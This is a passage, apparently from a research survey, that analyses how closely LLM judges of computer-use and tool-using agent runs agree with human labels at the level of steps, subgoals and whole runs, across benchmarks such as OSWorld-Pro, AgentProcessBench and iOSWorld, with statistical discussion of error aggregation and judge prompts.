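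## Agreement on single steps compared with agreement on whole trajectories

Checking a judge against one human verdict per run requires far fewer human labels than checking it against a label for every step. One verdict per run would be enough if judges that recognise successful runs also rated single steps well. *OSWorld-Pro* and *AgentProcessBench* allow a direct test of this, because the same judges rated both single steps and a larger unit. In both, judges that did better on the larger unit usually did better on steps too, but there are large exceptions.

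### Steps, subgoals and tasks in OSWorld-Pro

Wang and colleagues compare each judge with human labels at three levels. The table gives the results for the human reviewer and three of the GPT-5.6 judges.

| | Steps | Subgoals | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewer | 95.4% | 95.6% | 96.0% |
| Sol, maximum reasoning | 82.0% | 94.1% | 93.0% |
| Luna, maximum reasoning | 75.7% | 91.2% | 89.6% |
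| Sol, no reasoning | 74.8% | 83.8% | 86.5% |

Sol at maximum effort is 13 points behind the reviewer on steps but only 1.5 points behind on subgoals. These gaps aren't directly comparable, because the three columns report different statistics. The step figure is the average of four macro-F1 scores. The subgoal figure is raw agreement, the share of subgoals on which judge and human agree about whether the agent ever completed them. A judge that called every subgoal complete could score up to 77% on it, since agents never attempted the other 23%.

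The task figure measures how far the judge's overall score for a task is from the human one. If $c_t$ is the share of subgoals in task $t$ that the human marked as completed and $\hat{c}_t$ is the judge's share, then over $T$ tasks

$$\text{task figure} = 1 - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} |c_t - \hat{c}_t|$$

Sol's 93.0% therefore means that its score for a task is off by seven points on average.

Many step errors disappear at the subgoal level because a subgoal counts as complete if at least one step has the "completed" label. The feasibility and progress labels don't affect this, and neither does the position of the completed step. Suppose an agent spends steps 40 to 46 saving a file, and the human marks the subgoal as completed at step 44. A judge that instead marks completion at step 46 and gets the progress labels wrong on three other steps makes five step errors, including those at steps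 44 and 46, but no subgoal error.

Luna at maximum effort is close to this case. Its macro-F1 on progress is 52.8%, while random labels with the right frequencies would score about 50%. Its judgments still matched those of people on 91.2% of subgoals.

The best setting at one level can be the worst at the other. Of Sol's six reasoning settings, no reasoning scores best on feasibility (67.5%) and worst on subgoal agreement, while maximum effort scores worst on feasibility (61.9%) and best on subgoal agreement. A developer who chose a setting by subgoal agreement would get the one that is worst at recognising impossible steps.

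Errors in opposite directions cancel at the task level. If a judge wrongly accepts one of a task's ten subgoals and wrongly rejects another, it makes two subgoal errors but still gives the task the correct score. Within a single task, task-level agreement is therefore never lower than the share of subgoals judged correctly.

Sol's task figure is nevertheless lower than its subgoal figure, probably because the two are weighted differently. The subgoal figure pools all 2,814 subgoals, so a task with 15 subgoals counts three times as much as one with five, while the task figure counts every task equally. If weighting explains the gap, Sol does worse on tasks with few subgoals. The gap could also arise if the task score treats infeasible subgoals differently.

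Across the 18 combinations of model and reasoning effort, the step and subgoal figures correlate at about 0.86, partly because both use the completion labels. There are still clear reversals, such as when Luna's reasoning effort goes from low to high and its step figure rises from 70.6% to 72.9% but its subgoal figure falls from 88.5% to 84.0%.

### Step and outcome accuracy in AgentProcessBench

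Fan and colleagues also had their 20 judges predict whether each run had succeeded. Judges that were more accurate on outcomes tended to be more accurate on steps (correlation 0.81), as one would expect if both depend on general ability.

A correlation of 0.81 means that outcome accuracy accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in step accuracy between judges. With 20 judges, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.58 to 0.92, and it should be wider because many of the judges are versions of the same model. The remaining third matters in practice. Fan and colleagues point to LLaMA and Qwen judges that both predicted about 57% of outcomes correctly but differed markedly in step accuracy.

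The correlation also compares judges with one another, so it contains no information about single runs, such as whether a judge's step labels are more reliable on the runs whose outcome it got right. It doesn't show that the step labels are good enough to use either, because step agreement can rise with trajectory agreement across judges and still be low for all of them.

There is better evidence that step ratings contain information that outcome predictions lack. In the experiment on choosing among eight GAIA runs, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 picked a correct attempt for 37.7% of questions when it used its outcome predictions. Choosing the attempt with the highest share of steps it rated good raised this to 47.2%, or about 25 questions instead of 20. For the two strongest raters, outcome predictions did slightly better, probably by one question. A weak rater may gain more from step ratings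 because averaging over a whole run partly cancels its errors on single steps.

### How step errors combine into a verdict on the run

Whether errors cancel or accumulate depends on the rule that turns step ratings into a verdict. Suppose first that a run passes if any one of its $n$ screenshots passes. If the judge wrongly passes a screenshot with probability $f$ and its mistakes are independent, it wrongly passes the run with probability

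$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

If errors are independent, a judge with a 1% false-positive rate per screenshot has about a 39% chance of wrongly flagging at least one screenshot in a run of 50. To keep that chance at 5%, the rate per screenshot would have to be only 0.1%.

Errors also accumulate when every label in a run has to be correct. A judge with 95% step accuracy labels every step of a 20-step run correctly only 36% of the time ($0.95^{20}$). It would need a step accuracy of about 99.5% to get every label right in 90% of such runs.

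A majority vote has the opposite effect. Suppose each of 21 steps gives a hint about whether the run succeeded, and the judge reads each hint correctly 70% of the time. The majority of the 21 readings will be right in 97% of runs, while all 21 will be right in about one run in 1,800.

| Rule for the run | Quality of single judgements | Result for the run |
|---|---|---|
| Passes if any of 50 screenshots passes | 1% false positives | 39% false positives |
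| Correct only if all 20 steps are correct | 95% correct | 36% correct |
| Follows the majority of 21 steps | 70% correct | 97% correct |

Real mistakes tend to cluster, which makes the first two rules less harsh. If 50 similar screenshots provide only as many separate chances for a mistake as ten independent ones, the 39% falls to about 10%. But clustering makes the majority vote less reliable, since one misunderstanding can affect most of the votes. Converting a run-level score into a step accuracy therefore requires knowing both the rule and how much the errors cluster.

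### A whole-run judge and a single-screenshot judge

An experiment with phone agents shows how much the rule can matter. Jang, Woodside and colleagues (2026), in *iOSWorld*, built 26 iPhone apps for a fictional user and gave agents 133 tasks in them, such as finding the user's most common taxi route and booking a ride. Each task has a list of 4 to 13 criteria. They compared two judges, and their main one was GPT-5.4 Mini:

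- The whole-run judge receives every screenshot and action together with the agent's final answer. It marks each criterion and decides whether the run succeeded.
- The single-screenshot judge receives one screenshot at a time, with the agent's action and reasoning at that step, and lists the criteria that are now satisfied. A program then keeps the best result for each criterion, so a criterion that passes once stays passed.

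Four people labelled 128 runs by Claude Opus 4.6. Each person took a share of the runs and marked every criterion and the overall success.

| | Whole-run judge | Single-screenshot judge |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa on success of the run | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Kappa on the criteria | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Raw agreement on the criteria | 86% | 81% |
| Criteria that the judge passed and people failed | 79 | 188 |
| Criteria that the judge failed and people passed | 69 | about 20 |

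The last figure for the single-screenshot judge is estimated from its raw agreement on 1,094 criteria. That judge missed fewer satisfied criteria than the whole-run judge, but it passed about half of the roughly 360 criteria that human annotators marked as failed.

The human labels are for criteria and whole runs, not individual screenshots, so this result doesn't show that judges are bad at rating single steps. The judge may have been right about almost all of the screenshots. Runs in this setting averaged 34 steps, and if mistakes are independent, a false-positive rate of only about 2% per screenshot would be enough to pass half of the failed criteria.

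Some of those false positives may come from correct readings of a screenshot. If an agent adds the right item to a shopping basket and later removes it, the rule still counts the criterion as satisfied. Only the single-screenshot judge receives the agent's reasoning, and an agent's confident claim to have finished could mislead it. Jang and colleagues attribute the judge's leniency to the rule that any one screenshot can satisfy a criterion, which is probably the main cause.

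Even the whole-run judge can agree with an annotator more on individual criteria than on verdicts about whole runs. The annotator who agreed with the judge least on runs (kappa 0.64) agreed with it most on criteria (kappa 0.72). Jang and colleagues suggest that the disputed runs were borderline cases in which the agent satisfied most but not all of the criteria. Two raters can agree on seven of eight criteria and still give opposite verdicts because they disagree on the eighth.

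Kappa on whole runs also depended heavily on how strict the judge was. On the same 128 runs, the full GPT-5.4 reached only 0.51, far below its smaller version, because it rejected 27 runs that people had accepted and accepted only one that they had rejected. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest kappa, at 0.79. A larger model is not always a better judge of runs, and a low kappa on whole runs can result from a strict threshold rather than a poor understanding of the steps.

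### Process and outcome labels for web runs

An agent can also act well without achieving the user's goal, for example if it finds the right product but the shop has sold out. Rosset and colleagues built *CUAVerifierBench* to test whether a judge can distinguish acting well from achieving the goal. Every run has two human labels. The outcome label records whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. The process label comes from the score for the list of criteria described earlier, and a run counts as a process success if it earns at least 80% of the available points. The process label is one grade for the whole run, not a set of step ratings.

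The benchmark has two parts, both made up of runs by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft agent for web tasks. On 140 runs labelled by in-house experts, Microsoft's Universal Verifier agreed with the experts at a kappa of 0.64 on outcome and 0.59 on process. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, since the researchers used the same runs to improve the verifier.

For the other part, annotators working for the company Browserbase labelled 106 runs, with two people on each. They first judged each run without seeing the verifier's verdict, then saw its verdict and scores and said whether they agreed.

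| Comparison | Kappa on outcome | Kappa on process |
|---|---|---|
| Two annotators, before seeing the verdict | 0.57 | 0.36 to 0.45 |
| Verifier and annotators, before | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Two annotators, after seeing the verdict | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Verifier and annotators, after | 0.63 | 0.50 |

People agreed less about process than about outcome. Rosset and colleagues conclude that process is inherently more subjective, but the labelling method may also contribute. The lower figure of 0.36 comes from applying the 80% threshold to the annotators' scores, so two people who give a run 78% and 82% end up with opposite labels even though they almost agree. A low kappa for an overall process grade also does not prove that people must disagree about single steps, as the high kappas on *OSWorld-Pro* show.

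Rosset and colleagues claim that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. This looks right for process scores, which have a correlation of 0.61 between the verifier and the annotators and 0.62 between the two annotators. These correlations don't depend on the threshold.

The claim is much weaker for outcome. It rests on a kappa of 0.58 between the verifier and the annotators, but the researchers state elsewhere that the annotators gave these labels after seeing the verdict. The verifier's kappa against the blind labels is 0.39, compared with 0.57 between the annotators. The shortfall is probably larger than it looks, because the verifier is measured against the combined judgement of two or three people, which should be more reliable than one person's.

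The annotators changed 34 of their outcome judgements (16.6%) after they saw the verifier's verdict. In 31 of these cases, they changed a success to a failure, in agreement with the verdict. The published error rates imply that the number of runs finally labelled a success fell from about 30 to about 17. Most of the rise in kappa therefore comes from annotators changing their judgements to match the verifier's.

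Some of these changes were clearly corrections. One annotator had approved a search for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 because the agent had set all the right filters, but the annotator had overlooked a cheaper car visible in the results. Other changes may reflect deference, especially since the annotators only had to agree or disagree with a detailed written argument. New annotators could settle this by judging the 34 cases without seeing the verdict or the earlier labels.

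Annotators changed 25 process judgements, 21 of them to failure, but the two annotators of each run disagreed as often as before. The verifier's explanations seem to have made annotators stricter without giving them a shared standard for good execution.

The Universal Verifier also shows that a judge can look at screenshots one at a time without being too lenient. It rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion, extracts evidence from the most relevant ones, and then scores the criteria together. It approved about 1% of the in-house runs that people considered failures. The comparison with *iOSWorld* is rough because the runs and agents differ, but it supports the view that the rule for combining screenshots caused most of the false positives in *iOSWorld*.

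The verifier's final report lists the step at which each failure occurred, but none of the kappas above measures agreement on those steps. A developer who debugs with the verifier therefore relies on step-level output that the run-level results do not validate.

### Agreement on whole runs alone

Most published checks of judges use only run-level labels. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) established this approach. Experts reviewed 1,302 web runs and marked whether the agent succeeded, caused side effects or repeated itself. They agreed with one another 89.3% of the time. According to Rosset and colleagues, no judge had a precision above 70%, so the experts considered at least 30% of the runs each judge approved to be failures.

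The expert labels depend on how strictly people read the task. One of Rosset and colleagues' annotators rejected eight of 30 runs that the *AgentRewardBench* experts had labelled successful. In one of these, the task was to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but the agent opened a mattress advertisement whose picture was a phone screenshot.

A judge could agree with the experts on most of these runs without reading any of the actions. The experts labelled 663 of the 707 runs that exceeded their step limit as failures, and 312 of the 595 runs that the agent ended by itself as successes. A judge that approved only the runs that the agent ended by itself would therefore agree with the experts on 975 of 1,302 runs, or 75%, with a kappa of about 0.48. Its precision would be only 52%, so real judges are more useful.

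Run-level agreement is now considerably higher. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected 931 runs by four phone agents across 68 Android apps, about half of them successful. Two to four people labelled each run a success or a failure. Pairs of annotators agreed 88.4% of the time and settled their disagreements by discussion. The researchers tested six judging methods with five language models, and the 30 combinations agreed with the final labels on 76.4% to 90.9% of runs.

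The best combination was Gemini 3 Flash with a simple prompt and up to 48 screenshots. Its agreement rate of 90.9% is higher than the rate between annotators, but if annotators make mistakes independently, as assumed earlier, each one is right about 94% of the time.

Some of these judges had little information about the steps. One method, which gives the model only the last screenshot and a list of the elements on that screen, agreed with people on 76% to 84% of runs, depending on the model. The simple prompt reached 87% with GPT-5-mini when it contained the list of actions and only three screenshots. A judge that sees only the last screen can't tell whether an earlier step was useful or harmful, but it can recognise most successful runs because the result on a phone is often visible at the end.

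This approach also causes characteristic errors. Wang, Gu and colleagues examined 48 runs on which at least four of five methods failed with GPT-5-mini. In 12 of them, the judges relied too much on the last screenshot and missed earlier evidence that the agent had completed the task.

Run-level agreement is still the right measure for uses that need only a verdict on the run. Across the 30 combinations, more accurate judges also ranked the agents more as people did (rank correlation 0.89). Wang, Gu and colleagues then used four sources of reward to train an agent on Android tasks. A rule-based checker that judged 94.6% of runs correctly produced an agent that succeeded on 54.6% of the easier tasks. Success fell to 45.4% with a judge accuracy of 92.2%, and to between 39.9% and 42.6% with an accuracy of 88.8%. These rewards came at the end of the run, so the experiment doesn't show how well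 the judges would reward single steps.

### Agreement on the verdict but not on the cause

Judges also agree more about whether a run failed than about why. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet each classified every run as a real failure by the agent, a good result that the benchmark had rejected, or a broken task. For real failures, they also picked the earliest decisive problem from nine types, such as clicking the wrong control, repeating a plan that doesn't work, or stopping too soon.

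The two models had a kappa of 0.71 on the verdict but only 0.41 on the diagnosis. They gave different verdicts on about 11 of the 150 runs. On another 63 or so, they gave the same verdict but different causes. Even when both models agree that a run failed, their diagnoses would therefore often lead a developer to different parts of the agent.

These kappas compare two models with each other, not with people. Two human groups labelled 104 of the runs, including every run on which the models had disagreed. This selection makes the set unusually hard, so Dong and colleagues warn against treating its kappas as typical, but the four raters can still be compared on it. The human groups agreed with each other on 85.6% of verdicts and the models on about 89%, but each model agreed with each human group on only 76% to 82%.

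The selection should have lowered agreement between the models more than their agreement with people, because the set contains all of the models' disagreements and leaves out 46 runs on which they agreed. The models still agreed with each other more than with people, which suggests that they share mistakes or tendencies that people don't. A second language model is therefore a poor substitute for human labels when checking a judge, even for a simple verdict.

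Benchmark scores are not a safe substitute either. Dong and colleagues concluded that 23 of the 150 failure verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 cases the benchmark's checker had rejected a good result, and in the other seven the task was broken. If a researcher compared a judge with the original scores, a judge that assessed all 150 runs correctly would appear to be wrong on those 23.

### When run-level agreement says little about step ratings

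The published figures for *AgentProcessBench* allow an estimate of how much correctly judging a whole run helps in rating its steps. Suppose a judge always identifies correctly whether a run succeeded but cannot assess individual steps, so it labels every step of a successful run as correct and every step of a failed run as wrong. The table compares its estimated step accuracy with that of a judge that approves every step and that of the best judge Fan and colleagues tested, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview with reasoning.

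| Task set | Approves every step | Copies the outcome | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 53% | 73% | 75.8% |
| GAIA | 38% | 66% | 79.7% |
| BFCL | 77% | 59% | 81.8% |
| τ²-Bench | 66% | 66% | 83.4% |
| All four | 63% | 65% | 81.6% |

The judge that copies the outcome would have perfect run-level agreement, but its overall step accuracy would be only about two points higher than a judge that approves everything. On BFCL it would do much worse, because most steps in the failed runs there are correct. On HotpotQA it would come within three points of the best judge, because runs there average fewer than four steps and most steps in a failed run are wrong.

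Run-level agreement is therefore weak evidence about step ratings when runs are long and failed runs contain many good steps. Agents that work through several separate subgoals usually produce such runs, and these are also the runs for which developers most need step ratings.

Agreement on whole trajectories is also weak evidence of agreement on single steps when the final screen or answer shows the result, as in many phone tasks, or when the judge does not base its verdict on its step ratings. A judge might see that a file is missing, conclude that the run failed, and then pick a plausible step to blame. Its verdict would be correct even if it blamed the wrong step.

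Poor agreement on whole runs is just as hard to interpret when the verdict depends on the most favourable of many screenshots, because a small error rate per screenshot is then enough to make agreement poor. Good agreement under this rule would be strong evidence that the judge rarely passes a bad screenshot, since even a few false positives per hundred screenshots would lead it to pass noticeably more failed runs.

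Researchers who already have step labels can separate a judge's ability to assess steps from its ability to assess outcomes by reporting step agreement for failed runs alone. These runs all have the same outcome, so knowing it can't help a judge tell good steps from bad ones. Fan and colleagues publish the share of correct steps in failed runs for each task set but not the judges' step accuracy in those runs, although their labels are enough to calculate it.

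## The kinds of step on which judges and humans disagree most

Judges and people disagree on some kinds of step because the judge gets them wrong. On other kinds, the right label is unclear, so people also disagree with one another. A better judge or a clearer prompt could remove the disagreement on steps where two people nearly always agree, but the labelling rule itself needs work where they don't.

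### Feasibility and progress

*OSWorld-Pro* has the clearest examples of steps where it is mainly the judge that fails, because Wang and colleagues scored judges and a second human on the same four questions. The table gives macro-F1 for the human reviewer and for their best judge, GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum reasoning effort.

| Question about the step | Human reviewer | Judge | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
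| Which subgoal does it target? | 98.4% | 97.0% | 1.4 |
| Is the subgoal feasible? | 91.6% | 61.9% | 29.7 |
| Did the step make progress? | 94.1% | 74.7% | 19.4 |
| Did it complete the subgoal? | 97.6% | 94.3% | 3.3 |

Feasibility and progress account for about nine-tenths of the judge's total shortfall.

On feasibility, most of the judge's errors go in the same direction. Humans labelled 15.3% of cases infeasible, and the judge only 5.1%. If these percentages cover the same steps as the macro-F1 score, they determine how often the two agreed on that label. Let $a$ be the share of steps that both called infeasible. Both then called $1 - 0.153 - 0.051 + a = 0.796 + a$ feasible, and

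$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2a}{0.153 + 0.051} + \frac{2\,(0.796 + a)}{0.847 + 0.949}\right) = 0.619$$

This gives $a \approx 0.032$. Out of 1,000 steps, humans would call 153 infeasible, and the judge would find only about 32 of those, or one in five.

More reasoning made Sol less willing to call a step infeasible. Without reasoning, it used the label 9.7% of the time. The same calculation gives these estimates per 1,000 steps:

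| Sol's reasoning effort | Infeasible steps found | Infeasible steps missed | False alarms | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 99 | 43 | 67.5% |
| Maximum | 32 | 121 | 19 | 61.9% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning leads judges to overestimate feasibility. The estimates support this, but they also suggest that the total number of errors hardly changed (142 against 140). With reasoning, Sol raised fewer false alarms but missed more infeasible steps, and macro-F1 fell because it gives the rare infeasible label half the weight. This is still a loss for a developer who wants to know when an agent is attempting the impossible.

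The effect is less clear in the smaller models. Terra's feasibility score rose from 65.2% without reasoning to 67.4% at medium effort, then fell to 62.0% at maximum effort. Luna scored 58.9% both without reasoning and at maximum effort. Sol and Terra had their best progress scores at maximum effort.

Many infeasible steps come in long blocks. About 56 subgoals stayed infeasible throughout a run, and agents spent an average of 18.8 steps on each, so a judge that overlooks one obstacle can get about 19 labels wrong. These blocks contain only about 1,060 of the roughly 2,570 steps that humans labelled infeasible. The other 1,500 or so seem to belong to subgoals that humans considered feasible at some other point in the run. For example, if a spreadsheet program freezes, the agent can't insert a chart until it restarts the program. A judge therefore often has to recognise when a subgoal becomes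 possible or impossible.

Wang and colleagues suspect that judges do poorly on feasibility and progress because these questions are more subjective. The hidden menu option and the buggy edit described earlier are examples. The human reviewer and the annotators also agreed with each other least on these two questions.

Subjectivity can explain only part of the gap, though. The human reviewer scores 7 points lower on the question about feasibility than on the one about targets, while the judge scores 35 points lower. Ambiguous steps should also produce errors in both directions, but Sol at maximum effort missed about six infeasible steps for each feasible one it wrongly flagged. That imbalance seems more likely to come from the judge applying a different standard.

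### Different instructions for annotators and judges

The judge may have applied a different standard from the annotators, because its prompt omits several of their rules. The table compares the prompt with the annotators' rules.

| Point | Annotators' guidelines | Final judge prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed targets | The previous step's last subgoal or the next one | The same rule in nearly the same words |
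| Meaning of "feasible" | A list of obstacles, such as application bugs, missing files and unmet preconditions | No definition |
| Substitutes for a missing resource | The subgoal stays infeasible unless the substitute is a valid replacement | No rule |
| Meaning of "progress" | An observable, meaningful change toward the subgoal | No definition |
| Redundant checks | No progress | No rule |
| Labels after "infeasible" | Progress and completion must both be "No" | No rule |
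| Examples | A worked example that explains when each answer applies | Three sample answers, all "Yes" for feasible and progress |

Wang and colleagues do not test whether these differences affect the scores, so any effect is an inference from the two documents.

Leaving out the rule about substitutes would make the judge too lenient, and it was. For example, a task might ask an agent to insert the company logo from a certain folder, but the file isn't there, so the agent draws a simple logo and inserts that instead. Under the guidelines, the subgoal is still infeasible, so these steps count as neither progress nor completion. A judge without the rule could reasonably answer "Yes" to all three questions. More reasoning might make this worse, since a judge that thinks for longer can find more ways around an obstacle. This is speculative, but it would explain why Sol called fewer steps infeasible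 at maximum effort.

Without the rule about checks, a judge might similarly count a redundant check as progress. The sample answers could also encourage leniency, because language models often imitate examples in their prompts.

The scores are consistent with this explanation. The judge comes closest to the human reviewer on targets, the only question whose rule appears in the prompt. It also does well on completion without a definition, but "completed" probably needs less explanation than "feasible". However, feasibility may be harder to see in screenshots. The annotators also had to pass tests and received feedback on their work, so the written rules were not their only advantage.

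Wang and colleagues could test this by pasting the annotators' definitions into the prompt and judging all 305 runs again, which would cost about $15 with Luna or $250 with Sol. A large improvement in the scores would mean that the judges had lacked instructions. If the scores barely changed, it would be more likely that the judges fail to recognise the obstacles.

### Hidden mistakes and invented rules

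A detailed prompt doesn't prevent every error. The judges on *AgentProcessBench* received long instructions, and Fan and colleagues still found five common types of error in their ratings:

- The judge misses a small factual error or policy breach in a long message. An agent might explain a refund correctly in six sentences and give the wrong deadline in the seventh.
- The judge misses a flaw in the agent's reasoning, such as repeating a failed action without changing anything.
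- The judge misses a subtle problem with a tool call. The agent may choose the wrong tool, or enter a customer's name where the tool requires an account number.
- The judge condemns a correct step because it reads too much into a rule or imagines a constraint that doesn't exist.
- The judge misjudges whether an exploratory step is useful, neutral or wasteful.

Fan and colleagues don't report how often each type occurs.

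Omissions are probably among the hardest errors to notice. In one of the benchmark's runs, an agent accepts a user's claim without using a tool to verify it. The agent's message may look reasonable, so to find the error, the judge has to know that the claim needed checking and notice that the agent never checked it.

The type of error a judge has to catch also depends on the task. In HotpotQA and GAIA, many first errors occur at the first step, often because the agent makes an invalid tool call or starts with a poor search plan. In τ²-Bench, they tend to come later, when the agent breaks a policy or misunderstands a new request from the user. A judge that is good at checking call syntax could therefore do well on GAIA's early errors but miss many of those in τ²-Bench.

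A judge can also mark an acceptable step as wrong because it invents a constraint. Suppose a user asks for the cheapest flight and the agent books one that leaves at 6 a.m. A judge might mark the booking as wrong because the agent didn't ask whether the early departure was acceptable, although no policy requires that question. The judge's prompt lists several formatting habits that the judge must not penalise, perhaps because earlier versions penalised them.

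Under the error-propagation rule, one such false alarm can lead the judge to mark down the rest of a good run as well.

More reasoning might make a judge more likely to invent constraints. This would fit the earlier result on BFCL, where GPT-5.2 did worse with reasoning than without. But reasoning made Sol more lenient about feasibility on *OSWorld-Pro*, so it doesn't always make judges stricter.

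Missed details and invented rules are probably the judge's mistakes more than signs of an unclear standard, since whether a deadline is wrong doesn't depend on who reads it. The annotators also had official solutions to check against. But people overlook details too, as Jia and colleagues found with the *TRAIL* annotators. No one has published figures comparing human agreement across these types of error.

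### Neutral and exploratory steps

Fan and colleagues published confusion matrices showing how two judges, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, labelled the steps under each human label. Both judges did worst on the steps that humans had labelled neutral, often calling them correct. They also used "correct" too often in general, Qwen more than Gemini. People probably disagree more about neutral steps too, because the label covers actions whose value is uncertain.

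The same action can deserve any of the three labels. Suppose an agent opens ten pages of a newspaper's archive. If the user wants a count of all articles about a certain company, each step gets +1 because every page is necessary. If the agent is looking for one article and a page turns out not to contain it, that step might get 0. If the agent reopens a page it has already read, with no new purpose, the step gets −1. The judge has to understand why the agent is opening a page, because the tool call looks the same each time.

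The value of a neutral step may become clear only later, and the ban on hindsight required judges to ignore later evidence. According to Fan and colleagues, the value can also depend on whether another action would have been enough. Even people find this hard to judge, because the run contains no record of the actions the agent didn't take.

Judges may favour "correct" partly because it is often the best guess when they are uncertain. Humans labelled about 63% of the steps correct and only 5% neutral. If a judge assigns a step a 50% chance of being correct, a 30% chance of being neutral and a 20% chance of being wrong, answering "correct" maximises its expected accuracy. A judge that always picks the most likely label will therefore use "neutral" too rarely, even if it interprets that label correctly.

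Error propagation can also exaggerate the preference, because a single missed mistake can appear in the confusion matrix as several wrong steps labelled correct.

Neutral steps are the hardest to label, but there are only about 450 of them, too few to explain most of the disagreement. Gemini with reasoning disagreed with the human labels on 18.4% of all steps. Even if it got every neutral step wrong, those steps would account for only about 5 of the 18.4 percentage points. GAIA is an exception because neutral steps make up about 9% of its steps, so they could account for nearly half of Gemini's errors there.

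A developer who only wants to find harmful steps can treat "neutral" and "correct" as the same label, which removes any disagreement over which of the two applies. The distinction matters more in training, where a judge that labels aimless exploration "correct" would reward an agent for it.

### Visible actions and claims about meaning

A judge might do better on actions it can see on the screen than on claims about what those actions mean. Jang and colleagues report some evidence for this from *iOSWorld*. In one task, the agent must find a recent Chipotle order, match it to a credit card charge, find the receipt and write down any difference in price. A judge can easily check whether the agent opened the banking app, but it has to read and compare several screens to check whether the agent reported the difference correctly.

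The table shows how often their whole-run judge disagreed with a human annotator on different types of criterion.

| Type of criterion | Criteria | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Tap, select or click | 27 | 0% |
| Scroll or swipe | 2 | 0% |
| Type or enter text | 19 | 10.5% |
| Open an app | 270 | 11.5% |
| Send, submit or confirm | 127 | 11.8% |
| Search or filter | 23 | 13.0% |
| Identify or verify | 158 | 13.9% |
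| Report or answer | 166 | 15.1% |
| Other questions of meaning | 289 | 15.6% |

The judge made no errors on 29 taps and swipes, and Jang and colleagues therefore call it perfectly reliable on simple observable actions. But the sample is so small that the 95% Wilson interval for the error rate extends to about 12%, which is roughly the judge's error rate on opening apps.

The difference is smaller when the first six types are grouped as visible actions and the last three as questions of meaning. The judge disagreed with people on 10.9% of the 468 visible actions and 15.0% of the 613 questions of meaning. This difference is in the expected direction but could be due to chance, because criteria from the same run are not independent.

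It is also unclear whether the judge or the annotator caused the disagreements. Only one person marked each run, and Jang and colleagues note that questions of meaning also leave people the most room for interpretation. For example, two people may easily disagree about whether a summary is good enough.

The whole-trace kappas from Jia and colleagues show no consistent pattern. Judge and human agreed much less on tool calling than on tool selection, although tool calls are just as visible as the choice of tool.

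### The purpose of a step

Some studies label steps by what the agent was trying to do rather than how well it did it. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) used these labels in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* to look for lasting differences in how models behave as agents, such as how much they plan. They had GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, label 947,383 steps from 27,803 runs. For each step, the model chose up to three short quotes and assigned each to a broad action from the scheme by Gao and colleagues described earlier.

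To check the labels, one person annotated 56 steps from eight runs. The table shows how many of those steps the person gave each label and how many the model did. For each label, the number of steps where both used it can be calculated from these two counts and the published kappa.

| Label | Human | Model | Both | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 11 | 5 | 4 | 0.43 |
| Executing | 41 | 34 | 28 | 0.25 |
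| Deciding | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.24 |
| Planning | 11 | 22 | 7 | 0.22 |
| Reasoning | 8 | 18 | 4 | 0.14 |
| Grounding | 16 | 23 | 8 | 0.11 |
| Memory | 13 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Reflection | 6 | 2 | 0 | −0.06 |
| Evaluation | 7 | 9 | 0 | −0.16 |
| Learning | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

The pooled kappa is low, at 0.30. The person and the model never agreed that a step was "evaluation" or "reflection", and the model never used the label "memory".

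The sample is too small to rank the labels. The highest kappa, for retrieval, depends on only four shared steps. Two raters who chose seven and nine of the 56 steps at random would have none in common about 27% of the time, so the negative kappa for evaluation is no evidence that the person and the model understood the label in opposite ways.

Much of the disagreement may arise because the person and the model label different parts of a step. A step can contain a plan, an action and a comment on the previous result. If the person quotes the plan and the model quotes the comment, their labels differ even if they would agree about each passage. Agreement was much higher in the earlier test by Gao and colleagues, in which all raters labelled the same sentences, although that test used a different model and tidier text. People can therefore apply the labels fairly consistently when the passage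 is already chosen. Zhao and colleagues had only one annotator, so it isn't known how well two people would agree on whole steps.

Models also agree with one another on these labels. When Gao and colleagues had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro label the same agent runs, pairwise agreement on broad actions ranged from 0.69 to 0.86. The labels are therefore fairly reproducible across models, but a person might not choose the same ones.

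The low agreement makes behavioural traits harder to interpret. The model labelled twice as many steps "planning" as the person did, so an agent might appear to plan a lot because of steps that most people wouldn't call planning. Comparisons between agents could still be valid if the model makes the same errors for all of them, but Zhao and colleagues' check is far too small to test that.

### Long runs

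Judges also do worse on long runs. Fan and colleagues measured accuracy separately on the longest quarter of the runs in each of their four task sets. Step accuracy fell by 3.8 to 13.5 points on these runs, depending on the judge, and first-error accuracy fell by 10.8 to 21.7 points. Accuracy generally fell less for stronger judges. Gemini-3-Flash-Preview's accuracy fell a lot without reasoning but stayed relatively stable with it.

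Within each task set, longer runs lowered step accuracy. In the earlier comparison between sets, the best judge had higher step accuracy on the sets with longer runs, so those sets must have been easier to judge for other reasons.

Length may not be the direct cause, because long runs also tend to fail more often. About a quarter of GAIA runs have eight or more steps, and about 88% of those failed, compared with 67% of all runs in GAIA. Long runs therefore contain more wrong steps, and judges that tend to label steps "correct" will do badly on them even if length itself has no effect.

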